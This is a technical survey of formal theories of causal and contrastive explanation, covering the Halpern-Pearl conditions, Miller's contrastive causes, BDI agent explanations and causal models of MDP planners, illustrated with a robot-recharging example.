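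McAreavey and Liu point out that the 2005 definition gives no explanation in the first forest, because one of the four contexts contains no fire. This objection depends on how we choose K. If the listener has seen the fire and rules out that context, the 2005 definition also accepts lightning and the match as separate explanations. The irrelevant additions, such as "no service was due", are a more serious fault, since they remain even when K is chosen as Halpern and Pearl intended.

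In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Hana Chockler and Halpern discuss what happens without the allowance for extra facts. A 2021 paper by Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues required some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause. Suppose three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. Under that requirement, the only explanation of a win is that all three voted for the candidate. Likewise, a program might need only the ears and nose, or only the tail and hind paws, to label a picture "cat", but the explanation would have to include them all.

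EX1(a) sometimes makes an explanation longer. Halpern and Pass describe a listener who knows that Suzy threw a rock at the bottle, but not whether Billy threw one too, or whose rock arrived first if he did. Either throw guarantees that the bottle shatters, but if both threw, only the one whose rock arrived first is a cause. Only "both threw" passes EX1(a), because it includes the cause whichever rock arrived first.

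### When the guarantee is enough

Chockler and Halpern prove that for some models the causal condition follows from the guarantee. Suppose the variables that directly determine the outcome do not affect one another, every combination of their values is possible, and some combination prevents the outcome. In a context where the explanation and the outcome both hold, consider a smallest set of these variables whose values we could change to prevent the outcome. The set must include a variable from the explanation, because otherwise the explanation would still hold after the change and guarantee the outcome. Since the set is as small as possible, its values in that context are an actual cause.

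Low, Near and Service meet these assumptions, so with all eight contexts we could skip EX1(a). The argument doesn't work with only five contexts, because the change that prevents recharging in (1,0,1) is cancelling the service, which leads to (1,0,0), a context that EX1(b) no longer tests.

The guarantee is similarly limited in image classification. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes a set of pixels that a classifier labels "ladybug" when a mask covers the rest of the picture. Uncovering 20 more pixels changes the label to "adolescent newt", even though the classifier labels the whole picture "ladybug". The first set guarantees the label only when that mask covers all the other pixels.

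### Known facts and trivial explanations

Making EX4 optional solves a problem with the maintenance log. Under the 2005 conditions, an owner who reads in the morning that a service is due and sees the robot recharge at noon has no explanation for the recharging. With EX4 optional, "a service was due" is an explanation for her, though a trivial one. "It recharged because it recharged" is also a trivial explanation.

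The same change helps with the example of a fire in a chamber from which technicians had pumped out the air. If they know that someone struck a match inside, "oxygen got in" guarantees the fire and is a cause of it. The explanation is trivial only because the fire shows that there was oxygen.

A known fact can be a necessary part of a nontrivial explanation. Halpern's mathematical example explains why 4373 is the sum of two squares. The listener knows that 4373 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but not that it is prime, and is unsure whether it would still be the sum of two squares if it weren't prime. In a model where it would be, primality is not a cause, so "it is prime" fails EX1(a). The remainder is a cause in every relevant case, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome unless the number is prime, so it fails EX1(b). The explanation therefore needs both facts.

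Borner objects that the definition too readily leaves other facts out of an explanation. In one counterexample, a fire starts if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match and there is spilled benzine. The equation is the same as in the robot example. The listener knows that lightning struck and that if someone dropped a match, there was benzine. "Someone dropped a match" is then the only nontrivial explanation, although a match without benzine would not have started a fire. This explanation satisfies EX1(b) only because the lightning guarantees a fire in every context in K.

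Borner's own definition requires the explanation, together with facts the listener already knows, to guarantee the outcome in every context of the model, including those outside K. The answer then becomes "someone dropped a match and there was benzine". This answer seems right for ordinary listeners, who do not work out every consequence of what they know. The definition also prevents a separate cause from supplying the guarantee.

 

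### Partial guarantees

Few real explanations guarantee anything in every context. *Explaining Image Classifiers* therefore gives a partial explanation two scores, α and β. The first is the probability that some fact in the explanation is part of a cause, given that the facts and the outcome hold. The second is the probability that setting the facts would produce the outcome. With the probabilities used earlier for a listener who hasn't seen the robot recharge, the scores are:

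| Candidate | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Low = 1 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Near = 1 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Low = 1 and Service = 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Low = 1 and Near = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Service = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For these candidates, α equals the 2005 measure of goodness. The low battery has a β of 0.44, the probability that a dock is near or a service is due. This is below the probability of recharging given a low battery, which is 0.70. For this listener, learning that the battery is low raises the probability of a nearby dock from 0.40 to 0.60, but draining the battery would not bring a dock closer.

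Outcomes that nearly always happen are too easy to explain in this way. The probability that the robot does not recharge is 0.8, and "no service was due" explains this outcome with α = 1 and β = 0.88, although it leaves out the battery and the dock. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty with brain scans, where tumours are so rare that a single pixel can score highly as an explanation of "no tumour". They suggest using probabilities for patients with suspected tumours and requiring scores very close to 1, so that the explanation would have to cover all the likely sites.

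### Explanations without causal models

Halpern and Pass replace contexts with possible worlds, and interventions with statements about what would be true in the worlds closest to the actual one. They prove that their definition agrees with the 2016 one in causal models if the only statements allowed are variable values joined by "and".

Their version can also handle explanations that contain "or" and explanations about beliefs, such as "Alice would take a vaccine if she believed it was effective". It also allows backtracking, or reasoning from a change to what must have been different earlier. For example, a person might reason that if the robot's battery were full, it must have driven less that day, whereas an intervention that fills the battery does not change the day's mileage. Halpern and Pass can rule out backtracking by holding the context fixed.

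This freedom makes the results depend on which worlds count as closest. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw, and in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't either. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering, even though his rock never hit the bottle.

In another example, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. The structural definition counts his running away as a cause of the explosion, because some code would have worked. If Halpern and Pass don't allow "or" in the facts held fixed, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered had he stayed. That is more sensible for a long code that he doesn't know, but they concede that the structural definition's answer may be better for a one-digit code.

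Unlimited use of "or" would make the definition useless. Suppose a coin landed heads and the robot recharged. Then "the coin landed heads or the robot did not recharge" is true. If we hold this statement fixed and suppose the coin landed tails, the robot cannot have recharged, so the coin counts as a cause of the recharging. The same reasoning works for any fact, so Halpern and Pass have to restrict which statements one may hold fixed.

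### Sufficient and counterfactual explanations

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (short for explainable AI), leaves the listener's knowledge aside and asks whether an explanation is a safe guide to action. In his example, a bank grants a loan if

Income + 5 × Savings > 225,000,

where Savings = 0.3 × Income + Deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. These two facts guarantee the loan in the sense of EX1(b). But an applicant who hears only that they are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank would then refuse.

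Beckers distinguishes three kinds of guarantee:

- X = x is weakly sufficient if setting it produces the outcome in every context, provided nobody intervenes on anything else. This is EX1(b) with every context in K.
- X = x is directly sufficient if it produces the outcome whatever values we give to all the other variables. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan.
- X = x is strongly sufficient along a set of variables N, which includes the outcome, if it is directly sufficient for particular values of everything in N.

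A sufficient explanation pairs facts with a set N of variables along which those facts are strongly sufficient for the outcome. The applicant can use N to identify what to leave alone, which here is the savings. A good sufficient explanation has no unnecessary facts and no unnecessary variables in N.

In the robot program that checks the maintenance calendar first, a low battery and a nearby dock guarantee recharging. They don't determine whether the robot makes a battery trip or a service trip, so they are weakly but not strongly sufficient. Adding that no service was due makes them strongly sufficient along the two trip variables and the recharging. Halpern's conditions also require this addition, but for a different reason. Without it, the explanation fails EX1(a) in (1,1,1), where only the service is a cause.

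A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have guaranteed a different outcome. It consists of two sufficient explanations with the same N, one for the actual outcome and one for another outcome. The two explanations differ only in the values of X. For instance, an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 doesn't get the loan. If the savings stayed fixed, the applicant would need an income of just over 100,000. But savings rise with income, so just over 85,000 is enough, provided the applicant doesn't spend the increase.

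Beckers places actual causes between these two kinds of explanation. X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause if it is part of a good sufficient explanation in which x′ could not take its place. x′ can take its place only if the explanation still works without further facts or a larger N. For example, a fire in an office sets off sprinklers, which put it out before the building burns down. The fire is a sufficient explanation of the building's survival, as long as nobody interferes with the sprinklers. But the building would also have survived if there had been no fire, whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire is not an actual cause.

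Every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause, but not every actual cause is a counterfactual explanation. In the robot's original model, the context (1,1,1) has two good sufficient explanations. One is that service is due, and the other is that the battery is low and the dock is nearby. Each of these three facts is therefore an actual cause by itself, as under the 2005 definition. None is a counterfactual explanation by itself, because preventing the robot from recharging takes two changes, such as charging the battery and cancelling the service.

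## Why this action rather than another

Counterfactual explanations, and most questions about why an agent did something, depend on which other outcome we have in mind. Someone who asks why the robot recharged usually wants to know why it recharged rather than continuing its deliveries. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil.

People often leave the foil unstated, which can lead to misunderstandings. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

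Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short stories, each followed by a why-question or a related task. In one story, Sally opens a window in a hot room when she could have turned on the air conditioning. One group picked the foil, the alternative that the questioner had in mind. The other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what might happen next). GPT-5.2's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 10 of the 15 stories. Four older language models were less consistent.

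How common contrastive why-questions are depends on what people are looking at. In a user study in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), they made up 89.9% of the questions people asked about plans. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots and found much more variety. Why-questions had the second-lowest average importance of its 12 categories, and people cared most about how a robot would handle difficult situations.

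### Why a cause of the fact may not be an answer

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) gives the example of a program that labels a picture "crow". The bird's beak, feathers and wings all contribute to the label. But they don't explain why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", since magpies have them too. A better answer is that a magpie would have had white markings.

The philosopher Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions are not a special kind of question, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" Peter Lipton replied that the second question takes more to answer. To explain "P and not Q", we need the causes of P and the causes of Q's absence, but we can often explain the contrast with much less. Suppose a program tells insects apart by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers, and all we know about a picture is that the insect has four wings.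 We can't give all the causes of the program's label "bee", but we can say that it chose "bee" rather than "fly" because the insect has four wings instead of two.

Lipton proposes a difference condition, under which an answer to "why P rather than Q?" should name something that helped to cause P and had no counterpart among the events that led to Q's not happening. Miller turns this into a definition in which every answer pairs the actual values of some variables with the values they would have had under the foil.

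### Contrastive causes

To apply Miller's definition to the robot, we need to know what it does when it isn't recharging. Suppose it chooses its action as follows:

- If (Low and Near) or Service, it recharges.
- Otherwise, if Low, it stops and calls for help.
- Otherwise, it delivers its parcels.

The rule for recharging is the same as before. Let φ be the fact and ψ the foil. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of ⟨φ, ψ⟩ in a context if it meets these conditions:

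- **CC1.** X = x is a partial cause of φ, meaning that it is all or part of an actual cause.
- **CC2.** ψ is false.
- **CC3.** Some intervention W←w creates a situation in which X = y is a partial cause of ψ.
- **CC4.** Every variable in X has different values in x and y. This is the difference condition.
- **CC5.** X is maximal, meaning that no larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

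Miller uses the modified definition of an actual cause, though others would also fit.

In (1,1,0), the low battery and the nearby dock are each actual causes of recharging. If the foil is delivering, Low = 1 passes CC3, because a robot with a charged battery delivers if no service is due. Near = 1 does not pass, because the robot's deliveries don't depend on whether a dock is near. If the foil is calling for help, the results are reversed. The robot calls for help only when its battery is low, so a full battery can't be a cause of its doing so, but the lack of a dock can. (We can ignore the action itself, which is trivially its own cause.)

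| Question about (1,1,0) | Contrastive cause |
|---|---|
| Why did it recharge rather than deliver? | The battery was low rather than charged |
| Why did it recharge rather than call for help? | A dock was near rather than not |

*Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) points out that causes that explain a fact relative to one foil usually don't explain it relative to another.

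Lipton also described a contrastive explanation as an explanation of P on the assumption that either P or Q happens. Miller argues that the definition agrees with this. If the robot must either recharge or deliver, the context (1,0,0), where it calls for help, is impossible. The dock then can't be removed in (1,1,0), so the low battery is the only cause.

Another of Miller's theorems is that changing the values in all the contrastive causes would produce the foil. This is true in both rows of the table, but it can fail when the foil requires something unrelated to the fact. Suppose the robot has no parcels and would wait if its battery were charged. The lack of parcels did not cause the robot to recharge, so CC1 excludes it. The definition still gives the low battery as the reason the robot recharged rather than delivered, even though the robot would not have delivered anything with a charged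 battery.

A contrastive answer can also describe what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains why a vehicle took one road by supposing that it had taken another and finding that the journey would have been longer. Similarly, the robot's owner might want to hear that the battery would have run out halfway through the deliveries. Miller's definition can give this answer only if the model has a variable for what the robot predicted.

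### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation also takes account of what the listener knows. Relative to a set of contexts K, Miller requires the following:

- **CE1.** φ is true and ψ is false in every context in K.
- **CE2.** The pair is a contrastive cause in every context in K where X = x is true, with weak causes replacing actual causes in CC1 and CC3.
- **CE3.** X is minimal, meaning that no proper subset satisfies CE2.
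- **CE4.** X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others. Under some intervention, the same goes for X = y.

These closely follow the four conditions of 2005, but CE3, read literally, never removes anything. CE2 includes CC5, which already requires X to be as large as possible, so a smaller set would fail CC5.

Miller also gives a second version, which is easier to apply and which he presents as equivalent. We take part of an explanation of the fact and part of an explanation of the foil under some intervention. The two parts must use the same variables, differ in the value of every variable, and include as many variables as possible. McAreavey and Liu point out that the two versions are equivalent only if the fact and the foil are incompatible. They also show that the second version can use any definition of explanation.

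The choice of definition matters because a contrastive explanation inherits the faults of the definition it is built on. McAreavey and Liu return to Borner's example of lightning, a match and benzine, in which the listener knows that lightning struck. Under the 2005 conditions, one explanation of the fire is that lightning struck and nobody dropped a match. "Nobody dropped a match" then counts as a contrastive explanation of why there was a fire rather than no fire. McAreavey and Liu call this "seemingly nonsensical", and it does not arise under Halpern's later definition.

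### When the contrast makes an answer shorter

For a listener who has seen the robot recharge, one full explanation is "the battery was low and a dock was near". If the foil is delivering, the explanation is shorter: "the battery was low rather than charged". The dock is left out because it doesn't affect whether the robot delivers.

The low battery is not a full explanation by itself, but a contrastive explanation only has to be part of one. The listener therefore learns from this shorter answer what separates recharging from delivering, but can't be sure that the low battery sent the robot to the dock.

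A contrast doesn't shorten an answer that is already a single fact, such as "a service was due". It also doesn't help if everything in the full explanation would have to change for the alternative to happen. In another of Miller's examples, a program checks people's labels for pictures against a classifier's output. A picture passes if the two agree or if either is missing. One picture has neither, so it passes. It would fail only if it had both and they disagreed, so the contrastive answer mentions both, as the full one does.

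An adequate contrastive answer can even be longer than a full explanation. In (1,1,1), "a service was due" explains the recharging, but to get the robot to deliver, we would have to both cancel the service and charge the battery. Under Miller's definition, these are two separate contrastive causes, and a listener who hears only one may wrongly think changing that one alone would have been enough.

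Sometimes there is no contrastive explanation. Miller describes a planner that takes a preparatory step because a later action isn't possible yet. A listener who knows the planner's rules and goals can work this out, so under CE4 there is no contrastive explanation to give. If the listener doesn't know that the later action has a precondition, the explanation is the rule that states this precondition.

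### Two situations that came out differently

So far the foil has been something that didn't happen. An owner may instead ask why the robot recharged on Monday but delivered on Tuesday. Miller calls this a bi-factual question, because both outcomes are facts, and uses "counterfactual" for a question about an imagined alternative. (*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, uses the terms "congruent" and "alternative" respectively.) Doctors ask bi-factual questions to compare a patient with earlier patients who had similar symptoms but a different diagnosis.

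The definition is simpler here because it doesn't require imagining an intervention. X = x must be a partial cause of the first outcome in the first situation, and X = y must be a partial cause of the second outcome in the second. Each variable in X must take different values in the two situations, and X must again be maximal.

Suppose that Monday's context was (1,1,0) and Tuesday's was (0,0,0). On Monday, the low battery and the nearby dock were causes of recharging. On Tuesday, the charged battery and the lack of a service were causes of delivering. Only the battery's state was a cause on both days, so the difference in charge explains why the agent recharged on Monday but delivered on Tuesday. The dock was near only on Monday, but its distance did not affect Tuesday's deliveries.

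For a bi-factual explanation, the listener has a separate set of possible contexts for each day and must be unsure of both halves of the answer. Requiring uncertainty about both halves is too strict. The owner saw the robot deliver on Tuesday and can infer that its battery wasn't low, so the condition rules out the obvious answer. The same problem arises in Miller's example of a program that recognises one picture of a spider but not another, in which the spider has only seven legs. The listener already knows that the recognised spider has eight. Miller still mentions the eight legs because they provide the contrast. Including them seems right, but it violates the condition.

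People can also ask why two situations had the same outcome. Suppose the robot recharged on Monday because of its battery and on Wednesday, in (0,0,1), because of a service. No variable was a cause on both days, so this definition gives no answer, though the explanation is easy to state. Miller's general version covers cases where the model has changed. If an update to the robot's program made it recharge in a situation where it used to deliver, the explanation can include the new equation.

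### Agents with beliefs, desires and goals

Programmers build some agents from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A BDI agent chooses among plans for reaching its goals based on its beliefs. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, generates contrastive explanations directly from the agent's tree of goals and plans.

In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three plans:

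- **Kitchen,** if a staff card is available. The agent gets its own card or a colleague's, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.
- **Ann's office,** if Ann is there. The agent goes to the office, takes a coffee pod and makes coffee.
- **Shop,** if the agent has money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets coffee.

The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. It had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann was out. To explain why it fetched its card, the method collects six factors of three kinds. Desires are the goals above the action in the tree, except those that only offer a choice of plans, such as "get coffee". Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options. Valuings are preferences for the chosen option over other available options.

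For a contrastive question, the method finds the point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil separate. It drops the goals and conditions that both paths share, and any choices made above that point. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the questioner would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

If the foil is fetching a colleague's card, the paths separate only at the choice of card, and two factors remain. Going to the shop is also a valid foil, and the paths then separate at the top of the tree. Applying the same rules to it keeps all six:

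| Factor | Rather than a colleague's card | Rather than the shop |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | dropped | kept |
| It had its own card | kept | kept |
| A staff card was available | dropped | kept |
| Ann was not in her office | dropped | kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | kept | kept |
| It preferred the kitchen to the shop | dropped | kept |

Winikoff's method builds on research into how people explain their actions rather than on Halpern and Pearl's definition. Like that definition, it requires that the outcome actually occurred. If the agent never performed the action, the right answer to "why did you do it?" is "I didn't". The method also has a version of Lipton's difference condition, since it removes what the fact and the foil have in common.

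The method replaces the other criteria with rules about the tree. It selects a factor by its position in the tree, without testing whether the factor is a weak cause. Ann's absence is in the full answer because it ruled out a plan, even if the agent would have chosen the kitchen anyway. The method has no set K, so it doesn't check whether a factor would also have been a cause in other contexts the listener considers possible. Only the assumption about earlier actions prevents an answer from repeating what the listener knows.

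The method doesn't ensure minimality either. In the last column of the table, the answer includes Ann's absence and the choice of card, though neither helps to explain why the agent didn't go to the shop. The method keeps them because it removes factors by their position in the tree and doesn't test whether the answer would work without them.

Even so, contrastive explanations are often much shorter than full ones. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the two kinds of explanation for every action and every valid foil. Once full explanations had more than about 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant, so the difference grew as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics. People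 gave the shorter explanations mixed ratings.

These comparisons assume that the questioner names a foil. If the questioner doesn't, the method combines the answers for all valid foils. In the coffee example, going to the shop is a valid foil, so the combined answer again includes all six factors. Winikoff therefore suggests letting users state the foil, and Besch and Gerstenberg suggest the same for chatbots.

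## Causal models of planning and learning agents

Winikoff's method works because a programmer has written the agent's goals and plans as a tree, and a modeller could write the recharge equation because they knew the robot's rule. Many agents have no such tree or rule to copy. A planner computes its policy from probabilities and rewards, and a learning agent adjusts its policy by trial and error. To test whether a low battery caused such an agent to recharge, someone must first express its decisions as variables and equations. How they do this affects which questions they can answer and which of Halpern and Pearl's conditions they can apply.

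### Actions that can fail

Finzi and Lukasiewicz (2003), in *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic*, start from computer scientist David Poole's logic of actions. A theory in this logic consists of a list of the matters that chance decides, such as whether an attempt to pick up an object succeeds, and a set of rules. For example, a robot carries an object at time T+1 if, at time T, it was in the same place as the object, tried to pick it up and succeeded. The robot also carries the object at T+1 if it was carrying the object at T and did not put it down.

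The translation into a causal model is short:

- Each matter that chance decides becomes an exogenous variable.
- Every other statement, such as "the robot carries the object at time 1", becomes an endogenous variable that is true or false.
- The equation for a statement makes it true if the conditions of at least one of its rules hold.

A context is then one possible outcome of everything left to chance. If the theory gives probabilities for the individual chance outcomes, each context also has a probability. The translation also works in reverse for models with two-valued endogenous variables. For example, the recharge equation becomes two rules: recharge if the battery is low and a dock is near, and recharge if a service is due.

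The modeller can add the robot's own actions either as rules or as interventions. Interventions remove the actions from the model, so they can't be causes. Rules keep them in. Suppose an attempt to pick up an object would succeed at time 0 but fail at time 1. The robot waits at time 0, tries at time 1 and is left with nothing. If the actions are rules, waiting is an actual cause of this. It is not a but-for cause, because a robot that didn't wait still wouldn't have tried to pick anything up at time 0. We need a contingency that adds an attempt at time 0, which succeeds only if the robot isn't waiting. (Under the modified definition we can't add the attempt, so waiting is only part of a cause, together with the lack of an attempt.)

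Finzi and Lukasiewicz apply all four of the 2005 conditions to a robot that tries to pick up an object at time 0 and again at time 1. The second attempt is bound to succeed, but the listener doesn't know whether the first one did. K therefore contains two contexts:

| First attempt | Carries the object at time 1 | Carries an object at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | yes | yes |
| Fails | no | yes |

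Why is the robot carrying an object at time 2? One explanation is that it was carrying the object at time 1.

- **EX1** holds because the robot carries an object at time 2 in both contexts.
- **EX2** requires a test only in the first context, where the candidate is true. If the robot had not been carrying the object at time 1, the second attempt would still have succeeded, so this is not a but-for cause. But under a contingency in which the second attempt fails, the robot carries the object at time 2 only if it was carrying it at time 1.
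- **EX3** holds because the explanation is a single fact.
- **EX4** holds because the fact is true in one context and false in the other.

The listener is unsure whether the first attempt succeeded, but this is exogenous and can't be part of the answer. "It was already carrying the object" conveys the same information indirectly. Poole's own notion of explanation for this logic instead builds explanations from such chance events.

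Partial explanations carry over as well. In another example, the robot tries to pick up one object and later tries to pick up a second, but it can hold only one at a time. Each attempt has a 0.7 chance of success, independently of the other. The robot ends up without the second object, which leaves three contexts:

| First attempt | Second attempt, if its hands were free | Probability |
|---|---|---|
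| Succeeds | would succeed | 0.49 |
| Succeeds | would fail | 0.21 |
| Fails | fails | 0.09 |

"It was carrying the first object" is true in the first two contexts, but it is a cause only in the first. In the second, the robot would have failed anyway, and no contingency can change this because the failure is exogenous. The explanation's goodness is therefore 0.49/0.70, or 0.7. In the television example, the unknown fault lowered the goodness of the faulty-tube explanation in the same way.

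Finzi and Lukasiewicz use the original 2001 test for a weak cause, so their definition would also accept "the battery was low" as a full explanation of the recharging. A more important limit for explaining agents is that their examples take the robot's actions as given, so they explain why the robot is holding an object but not why it tried to pick one up. A modeller could add rules for choosing actions, but a planner doesn't start with such rules.

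### Modelling how a planner chooses

Nashed and colleagues explain why an agent chose an action. They point out that their method can't explain why an action with uncertain results had the result it did. The explanandum is the event that the policy picks action a in state s, or π(s) = a. For a contrastive question with the foil a′, it is the event that π(s) = a is true and π(s) = a′ is false.

Nashed and colleagues use two causal models. The first is for questions about the agent's current state. State factors such as Low, Near and Service determine the state, and the state and the policy together determine the action. For the delivery robot, the model is the recharge equation written as a table with a row for each state. With the policy held fixed, the model gives the action the agent would have taken in a different state, so it works for bad policies as well as good ones.

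The second model keeps the state fixed and represents the calculation that produces the policy. Its variables are the reward R(s,a,s′) for each transition, the probability T(s,a,s′) of each transition, the value V(s) of each state and the resulting choices of action. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′)·[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

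The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) reduces the weight of later rewards. The policy picks the action with the highest expected value. We can now ask what the agent would have done if a reward or a probability had been different.

Suppose the delivery robot has a low battery and a dock nearby. If it recharges first, its next delivery will be late and worth 4. If it delivers at once, it has an even chance of arriving on time, which is worth 10, and of running out of charge, which is worth −20. Delivering at once has an expected value of 0.5·10 + 0.5·(−20) = −5, so the robot recharges. Here is the effect of some interventions:

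| Intervention | Expected value of delivering at once | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | recharge |
| Running out is worth 0 | 5 | deliver |
| The chance of arriving on time is 0.9 | 7 | deliver |
| Arriving on time is worth 20 | 0 | recharge |
| Running out is worth −10 | 0 | recharge |
| Running out is worth −10 and arriving on time is worth 20 | 5 | deliver |

The penalty for running out and the chance of arriving on time are both but-for causes of recharging. If 20 is the highest reward the model allows, the reward for arriving on time is not a but-for cause. It is still a weak cause, because changing it would change whether the agent recharges under the contingency that running out is worth −10.

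If the model allowed a reward of 30, the reward for arriving on time would be a but-for cause too, since 0.5·30 + 0.5·(−20) = 5. The result therefore depends on the range of possible values, which someone has to choose. The exact method also needs a finite list of values for each reward and probability. In one of Nashed and colleagues' test problems, rewards range from −100 to 100. One goal already has a reward of 100, so no permitted change to that reward can make the route to the goal more attractive, and the reward is not a cause of the robot going the other way.

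### What to make exogenous

In the second model, only the discount factor is exogenous. Nashed and colleagues think it is unlikely to be a direct cause of any behaviour they want to explain. This seems wrong for some agents. A robot that discounts the future heavily may pass a charging dock because its battery will not run out for several hours. Its heavy discounting would then be a good explanation, but this model excludes it.

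The first model treats rewards, transitions, starting states and discounting as exogenous. An earlier version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022), gives this model no exogenous variables. Both versions keep the policy fixed, so an action has the same causes in each.

Modellers can also make more of the second model exogenous. For example, if they make all the rewards exogenous, the remaining explanations contain only transitions. This reduces computation but removes contingencies as well as possible causes. In the delivery example, making the penalty for running out exogenous would rule out the contingency in the last row of the table. The reward for arriving on time would still be a weak cause, but only because of other contingencies, such as a 0.7 chance of arriving on time. Delivering at once would then be worth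 1 with the actual reward of 10, and 8 with a reward of 20.

Nashed and colleagues considered combining the two models but decided against it because the combined model would take more computation and, in their view, allow no new types of inference. With separate models, however, a contingency can't combine a change to the state with a change to a reward.

### Four types of explanation

The two models lead to four types of explanation, which Nashed and colleagues name after the part of the decision problem that the answer cites:

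| Type | What the answer cites | Possible answer for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| F | Factors of the current state | The battery was low |
| R | Rewards | Running out of charge is very costly |
| T | Transition probabilities | A low battery often runs out on the way |
| V | Future states and their values | Recharging leads to a state with a full battery |

They illustrate the types with a robot on a grid that has four goals, some hazardous squares and places for repairs. The robot knows its location, what kind of square it is on and how long it has before it breaks down.

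In an example of an F-type question, the robot moves left when it has two steps remaining before it breaks down. The remaining time is one cause of this move, because the robot would break down before reaching a nearby goal.

The R-type examples are about why the robot turns left at a fork. If repairs carry a small penalty, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of the turn. If repairs earn a reward instead, only one of those two goal rewards is still a cause, because the robot now plans to get repaired repeatedly. Nashed and colleagues point out that this can alert a designer to a badly specified objective.

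In the T-type examples, turning left may lead to either of two goals. The probability of reaching one rather than the other is a cause of the turn when the goals have different rewards, but not when the rewards are equal. The probabilities for a right turn are a cause in both cases.

Unlike the other types, V-type explanations don't always use the test for a weak cause, because intervening on the value of a future state would break the equation that ties it to the values of other states. For distant states, Nashed and colleagues instead find the ones that contribute most to the value of the current state and cite factors these states share. At the fork, the most influential future leads to a goal worth 80, although a left turn is more likely to lead to one worth −50.

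### Plans with a finite horizon

A robot can drive from the depot to the dock and back, so the value of being at each place depends on the value of being at the other. This makes the second model cyclic. If the planner looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, Nashed and colleagues remove the cycle by making a separate copy of each state for every step at which the robot could reach it. The value of the depot at step 1 then depends on the value of the dock at step 2, which depends on the value of the depot at step 3. This is the same remedy as putting times on the battery variables.

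They prove that the resulting graph preserves all the causal relationships in the planner's choice of action. Its arrows run from later states to earlier ones because the variables represent steps in a calculation, and the planner must compute the values of later states before it can choose its current action.

For problems without a finite horizon, they leave out everything beyond a chosen number of steps, so the result is only approximate. The state-factor model, however, always has three layers and is exact for any planning problem with discrete states.

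"Exact" here describes the planner's calculation, not the world. If the planner overestimates how quickly the battery runs down, the explanation will contain the wrong probability. It is still the correct answer for someone who wants to know why the robot recharged, and it may help them find the mistake.

### A single known context

Nashed and colleagues test for causes only in the actual context. This is natural for a planner, because an agent that uses an MDP always knows its current state. But they don't define a set K of contexts that the listener considers possible. They keep the test for a weak cause and a form of minimality, but drop non-triviality and the requirement that the facts be a cause in every context where they hold.

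They keep AC3 as their minimality condition, which covers one context, rather than EX3, which covers all of K. The table shows the difference for the delivery robot under the updated (2005) test. In the last column, the listener knows the recharge rule and has seen the robot recharge.

| State (Low, Near, Service) | Actual causes in this state | Explanations that are true in this state |
|---|---|---|
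| (1,1,0) | Low; Near | Low and Near; Low and no service; Near and no service |
| (1,1,1) | Low; Near; Service | Service; Low and Near |
| (1,0,1) | Service | Service |
| (0,1,1) | Service | Service |
| (0,0,1) | Service | Service |

In (1,1,0), a system that reports only the low battery gives a true cause, but the listener may wonder whether a dock was near. They can tell only by drawing the inference from "because" that Harding and colleagues describe. Nashed and colleagues use a sentence template that can list several causes, which solves the problem in this state. In (1,1,1), however, a full list contains all three facts, when "a service was due" would be enough.

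Adding the missing conditions would first require changing the models. In the state-factor model, the current values of the factors are constants in the equations, so two contexts never differ in whether the battery is low. To represent a listener who is unsure about the battery, the modeller could give each factor its own exogenous variable, as in the recharge model, or let K contain pairs of a model and a context. The same goes for rewards. A listener may not know how bad it is to run out of charge, but in the second model the contexts differ only in the discount factor.

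The agent would then have to test each candidate in every context in K where it is true. If the listener is unsure of 20 two-valued factors, K can contain over a million contexts. The agent would also need to know or guess which contexts belong in K.

In return, the answers would fit the listener better. In one of Nashed and colleagues' examples, a car changes lanes because it is in the left lane, it is 2 seconds from a collision and the right lane is empty. A passenger can see from the window that the car is in the left lane and that the right lane is empty. If K reflected this, the estimated time to a collision could be enough by itself, and EX3 would then remove the other two facts.

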